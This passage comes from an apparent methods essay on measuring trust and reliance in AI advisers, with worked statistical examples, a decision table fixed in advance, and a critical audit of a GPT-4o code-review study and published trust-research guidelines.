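The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the model's effects are measured on the logarithm of the odds. A version effect of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) would then be right about 82% of the time (odds of about 4.5 to 1).

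The reviewer effect accounts for some reviewers being better than others, and the case effect for some cases being harder. The version effect should also be allowed to vary between reviewers and between cases, since explanations may help with some code changes and mislead with others. Adding a term for whether the advice was right, and letting the version effect depend on it, shows whether explanations work differently when the advice is wrong. Another term can account for reviewers improving or tiring between the first version and the second.

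Trust ratings need separate treatment because researchers can use them to answer two questions. One is whether reviewers who trust the adviser more follow it more than other reviewers do. The other is whether the same reviewer follows it more when their trust is higher. The answers can point in opposite directions, as with these two invented reviewers.

| | Trust, version A | Verdicts followed, version A | Trust, version B | Verdicts followed, version B |
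|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 2 | 7 of 12 | 3 | 6 of 12 |
| Second reviewer | 4 | 11 of 12 | 5 | 10 of 12 |

On average, the second reviewer's trust is two points higher than the first's, and they follow four more verdicts. But each reviewer follows one fewer verdict when their own trust is a point higher. A single regression line through all four results rises by 1.4 verdicts per point of trust, which describes neither the difference between the reviewers nor the change within each one.

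An analysis can separate the relationship between people from the relationship within a person by entering two numbers for each trust rating: the person's average and how far the rating lies above or below it. Srinivasan and Thomason's pooled correlations between trust and switching mix the two relationships. The researchers also tried calculating a score for each user first, but they had to leave out users with fewer than three usable decisions, and most groups then had fewer than ten people for the comparisons at low or high trust.

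With only two trust ratings per reviewer, the code-review study can show little more than whether the reviewers whose trust rose most also changed their reliance most. Even a clear relationship within people would not prove that trust changed behaviour, because a run of good advice could raise both trust and reliance. If people rate their trust before making the decisions it is supposed to predict, those decisions cannot have influenced the rating, but a shared cause is still possible.

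### Estimating the error in surveys and logs

When a questionnaire and a log cover the same behaviour, researchers can estimate the error in both without treating either as the truth. They need a multitrait-multimethod design, which measures several things (the traits) in several ways (the methods). For each person, the model treats a measurement as a sum:

measured value = trait + method effect + random error

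A method effect influences every measurement made with the same method. For example, some people give high ratings on every question, and a log will undercount every activity of someone who often switches to another device.

Researchers can use the correlations between measures to separate the effects of traits, methods and errors. Suppose they use both questions and logs to measure how often reviewers open explanations and how often they follow advice. Suppose also that the traits, methods and errors are unrelated to one another, and that the share of variation due to each is the same in every measure.

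| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same behaviour, different methods | 0.50 |
| Different behaviours, same method | 0.35 |
| Different behaviours, different methods | 0.15 |

Two methods of measuring the same behaviour share only the trait, so their correlation of 0.50 means that the trait accounts for 50% of the variation. Sharing a method raises the correlation between different behaviours from 0.15 to 0.35, so the method accounts for 20%. Random error accounts for the remaining 30%. Dividing 0.15 by the trait's share, 0.50, gives a true correlation of 0.30 between the two behaviours. Real studies usually need at least three traits and three methods, because these shares differ from one measure to another.

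*Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys* (Cernat, Keusch and colleagues, 2024) used this design to study smartphone use by 1,815 people in Germany. The traits were calls, text messages, photos, social media and web browsing. Three of the methods were survey questions: a five-point frequency scale, a seven-point one, and an estimate of hours and minutes per day. Each person answered two of the three, in surveys about two weeks apart. The other two methods used 30 days of tracking data, one to count how often people did each activity and the other to measure how long they spent on it.

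On average, only about 35% of the variation in the measures reflected the behaviour they were meant to capture. Logs were generally better than survey questions, and logged durations were the best of all, but logs did especially badly for messages and photos. The tracker recorded which app people used but not what they did in it, and people could pause it or use another device. Among the survey questions, the seven-point scale did best.

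The 35% figure may overstate the error, because the model treats all the methods as measuring the same thing and counts any difference in what they measure as error. Surveys and logs may have captured partly different things, such as how much people feel they use their phones and how much they actually use them. For many activities, survey answers and logs hardly correlated, and each source's quality looked much higher when Cernat and colleagues analysed it separately.

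The design suits behaviour that people can report and a log can record, such as time spent on explanations or the number of verdicts followed. Entering a trust questionnaire and a reliance log as two methods of measuring one trait would be a mistake, because the model would treat the real difference between an attitude and a behaviour as error. The model also cannot detect a bias in the averages. It needs far more people than the 40 in the code-review study, so most teams will have to use estimates from larger studies.

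### A decision table fixed in advance

Before collecting data, the team can agree on what it will conclude from each combination of self-report and log results. It first has to define "improved". One workable rule is that a measure has improved if the 95% confidence interval for its gain lies entirely above zero and the estimated gain is at least the smallest worth having. It has not improved if the whole interval lies below that smallest gain. Any other result is inconclusive, and the team needs more data before it can draw one of the agreed conclusions.

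| Ratings | Behaviour | Conclusion allowed | Rival explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | Improved | Reviewers rate version B higher and decide better with it | Novelty or the mere presence of extra text caused both | Add a version with placebic explanations |
| Improved | Not improved | Reviewers rate version B higher, without a worthwhile gain in accuracy | Politeness; persuasive but uninformative text; cases too easy to leave room for improvement | Hide who built it; score right and wrong advice separately; use harder cases |
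| Not improved | Improved | Version B helps reviewers decide, although they do not rate it higher | The explanations take effort or expose the adviser's mistakes; ratings were already near the top | Interview reviewers; see whether they keep using the explanations |
| Not improved | Not improved | No worthwhile gain on either measure for these reviewers and cases | Reviewers ignored the explanations, or these were poor | Check open rates and reading time; test understanding |

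"Behaviour" here means the primary outcome, which is accuracy in the code-review study. More agreement with the adviser would not count as an improvement.

The result in the third row can still be a problem for a product. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue that people will not use an explanation they dislike, even if it helps them. But if explanations reveal how often the adviser is wrong, a fall in trust may be justified, and would then not be a reason to redesign the explanations.

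Suppose average trust in the code-review study rises by 0.4 points with version B. If individual changes vary as much as in Gao and colleagues' data, the 95% interval would be about 0.16 to 0.64. If the team had set 0.3 points as the smallest rise worth having, this would count as an improvement in trust.

In the invented data from the previous section, decisions were 75% accurate with version A and 77% accurate with version B. A rough interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to 7.6 points, which includes both zero and the 5-point gain the team wanted. The results are therefore consistent with either of the first two rows of the table, and the team should report that version B raised trust and may or may not have improved decisions.

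The two reliance rates show much clearer changes. The correction rate rose by 25 points (roughly 13 to 37) and the resistance rate fell by 25 points (roughly 10 to 40). If the team chose its main outcome afterwards, it could cite the correction rate as a success, while critics could cite the resistance rate as a failure. The next step would be to add reviewers or cases, and to include placebic explanations to test whether the explanations' content made any difference.

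### Auditing a real study of code review

Gao and colleagues' experiment resembles the invented study. In May 2025, they recruited 34 people with programming experience through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. About half worked as developers or software engineers. Each participant decided whether to accept or reject nine real changes to a collection of Python programs, three with each version of an assistant based on the language model GPT-4o.

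Every version recommended either accepting or rejecting the code change. One gave only the recommendation, and a second added review comments averaging 320 words per change. The third included the same comments and highlighted parts of the code, with further explanations that appeared when participants hovered over them. Participants had to explain every decision in writing. After reviewing three changes with a version, they rated their trust in it on seven items.

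Average trust was 3.41 out of 5 with the verdict only, 3.77 with comments and 3.99 with full explanations. People agreed with the assistant in 67% of decisions with the verdict only, 89% with comments and 77% with full explanations. The table compares the versions. Gao and colleagues corrected the p-values for three comparisons.

| Comparison | Trust | Corrected p | Agreement | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
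| Comments against verdict only | +0.36 | 0.14 | +22.5 points | 0.0002 |
| Full explanations against verdict only | +0.58 | 0.00015 | +10.8 points | 0.23 |
| Full explanations against comments | +0.22 | 0.28 | −11.8 points | 0.06 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that people trusted full explanations most but agreed most often when they saw only the comments. They suggest the extra detail may have given people more to object to. But neither difference between these two versions is significant after correction. Gao and colleagues present their broader theory as a hypothesis for future research.

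Two non-significant results do not show that trust and agreement moved together, either. A direct test would put each person's changes in trust and agreement on a common scale and compare them. If the two changes were unrelated across people, the published figures imply a t-value of about 2.9, which would be significant. The difference between the changes may be real, but it was not among the study's stated hypotheses, and this calculation does not solve the problems with the design.

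One such problem, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that a programming error made some combinations of code changes and version more common than others. Suppose people agree with the assistant on 70%, 80% and 90% of decisions in three sets of changes, whichever version they use. If half the participants given full explanations see the hardest set and a quarter see each of the others, their average agreement is 77.5%. If half of those given comments see the easiest set and a quarter see each of the others, theirs is 82.5%. Full explanations would then seem to lower agreement by 5 points even though they had no effect. The analysis averaged each person's three decisions and did not include case effects, which could have corrected for this. Gao and colleagues have shared their data, so others could fit a model that includes case effects.

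Agreement also did not measure appropriate reliance, because the assistant's recommendation always matched what the project had actually decided, and participants never had a chance to resist wrong advice. Every disagreement was therefore a mistake by the study's own standard of correctness, although Gao and colleagues suggest that the lower agreement with full explanations may reflect better-calibrated trust. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the recommendation, so coincidental agreement cannot be separated from reliance. The researchers propose a follow-up that combines each level of explanation with both right and flawed recommendations.

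The written reasons offer limited support for the idea that people object more when explanations are more detailed. Every comment doubting the assistant's reasoning came from the version with full explanations. But only 3.4% of the coded reasons mentioned the AI, and people who saw only a verdict had no reasoning to dispute.

The trust questionnaire has weaknesses too. All seven items are positively worded, so a habit of agreeing raises the score. One item is about whether the system works quickly, and another is about whether people like using it. Scores on the item perhaps closest to trust, about feeling safe to rely on the system for the right answers, did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.08).

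The response times are even less informative. Average time per change was 166 seconds with full explanations, 148 with comments and 164 with the verdict only, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.57). This does not show that explanations take no extra time, because the timer ran from when the page loaded until the participant moved on. It therefore included typing the reason and any breaks, and the paper describes no rule for idle time.

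One response with full explanations took 1,157 seconds. Replacing it with the median for that version would lower the version's average by 10 seconds, more than half of its 19-second difference from comments. The medians were much closer together, at 130 seconds with full explanations, 124 with comments and 132 with the verdict only.

The medians also suggest that most people probably read only part of the text. The comments and further explanations averaged almost 800 words per change. Skimming all of that at 6.5 words per second would take about two minutes, leaving a typical participant eight seconds to look at the code, decide and write a reason. The study reports no data on hovering, so we don't know which parts people read.

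Sessions lasted from 4 to 120 minutes. The shortest allowed less than 28 seconds for each of the nine changes, even if the participant answered the questionnaires instantly. Some people finished the pilot so fast that Gao and colleagues made the written reasons compulsory to discourage shallow reviews. They excluded nobody from the main study and report no check for reasons written by AI. A second analysis without the fastest participants would show how much they affect the results, though a short session does not prove that someone cheated. The longest session may include breaks between tasks.

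The data therefore support two main conclusions about these participants and code changes. Full explanations raised trust ratings compared with a bare verdict, and review comments raised agreement with the recommendations, all of which were correct. The uneven assignment of cases leaves some doubt about both conclusions. The study does not show which version is faster, or which leads to better reviews when the assistant makes mistakes.

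### What published guidance recommends

Several of the 16 guidelines from Vereschak and colleagues would make studies that use both kinds of measure easier to interpret. They advise researchers to define trust, which only 22 of the 83 papers they reviewed had done, and to give participants something to lose, because trust involves vulnerability. They also recommend using established questionnaires, reporting statistics to show that these still work in the new study, and scoring behaviour against the system's accuracy.

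*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a 2025 computer science seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It treats trust and reliance as separate outcomes and recommends measuring both perceived and actual understanding. It also cautions that the questionnaire from which Gao and colleagues took their items tends to include concepts other than trust.

In the report's sample design for a hospital study, nurses choose which of ten patients should get the one free intensive care bed, then see an AI's ranking and decide again. One group sees only the ranking, and two others also see an explanation, with each group getting a different kind. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results for right and wrong advice separately. After all the decisions, nurses rate their trust, satisfaction and perceived understanding. In an optional test before these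 ratings, they predict the AI's rankings for new patients.

This design follows most of the steps above but doesn't specify how many decisions each nurse makes. With 20 decisions, each nurse would see only four wrong recommendations, too few to estimate that nurse's resistance rate reliably.

The two sets of guidance disagree about investment games, in which participants stake points on the AI. Stumpf and colleagues list them as a way to measure reliance. Vereschak and colleagues advise against them because, when played between people, they don't separate trust from generosity and the fear of betrayal. That objection seems weaker if participants bet on whether the AI's next answer is right, since they have no one to be generous to. But betting a few points carries much less risk than sending a patient away from intensive care.
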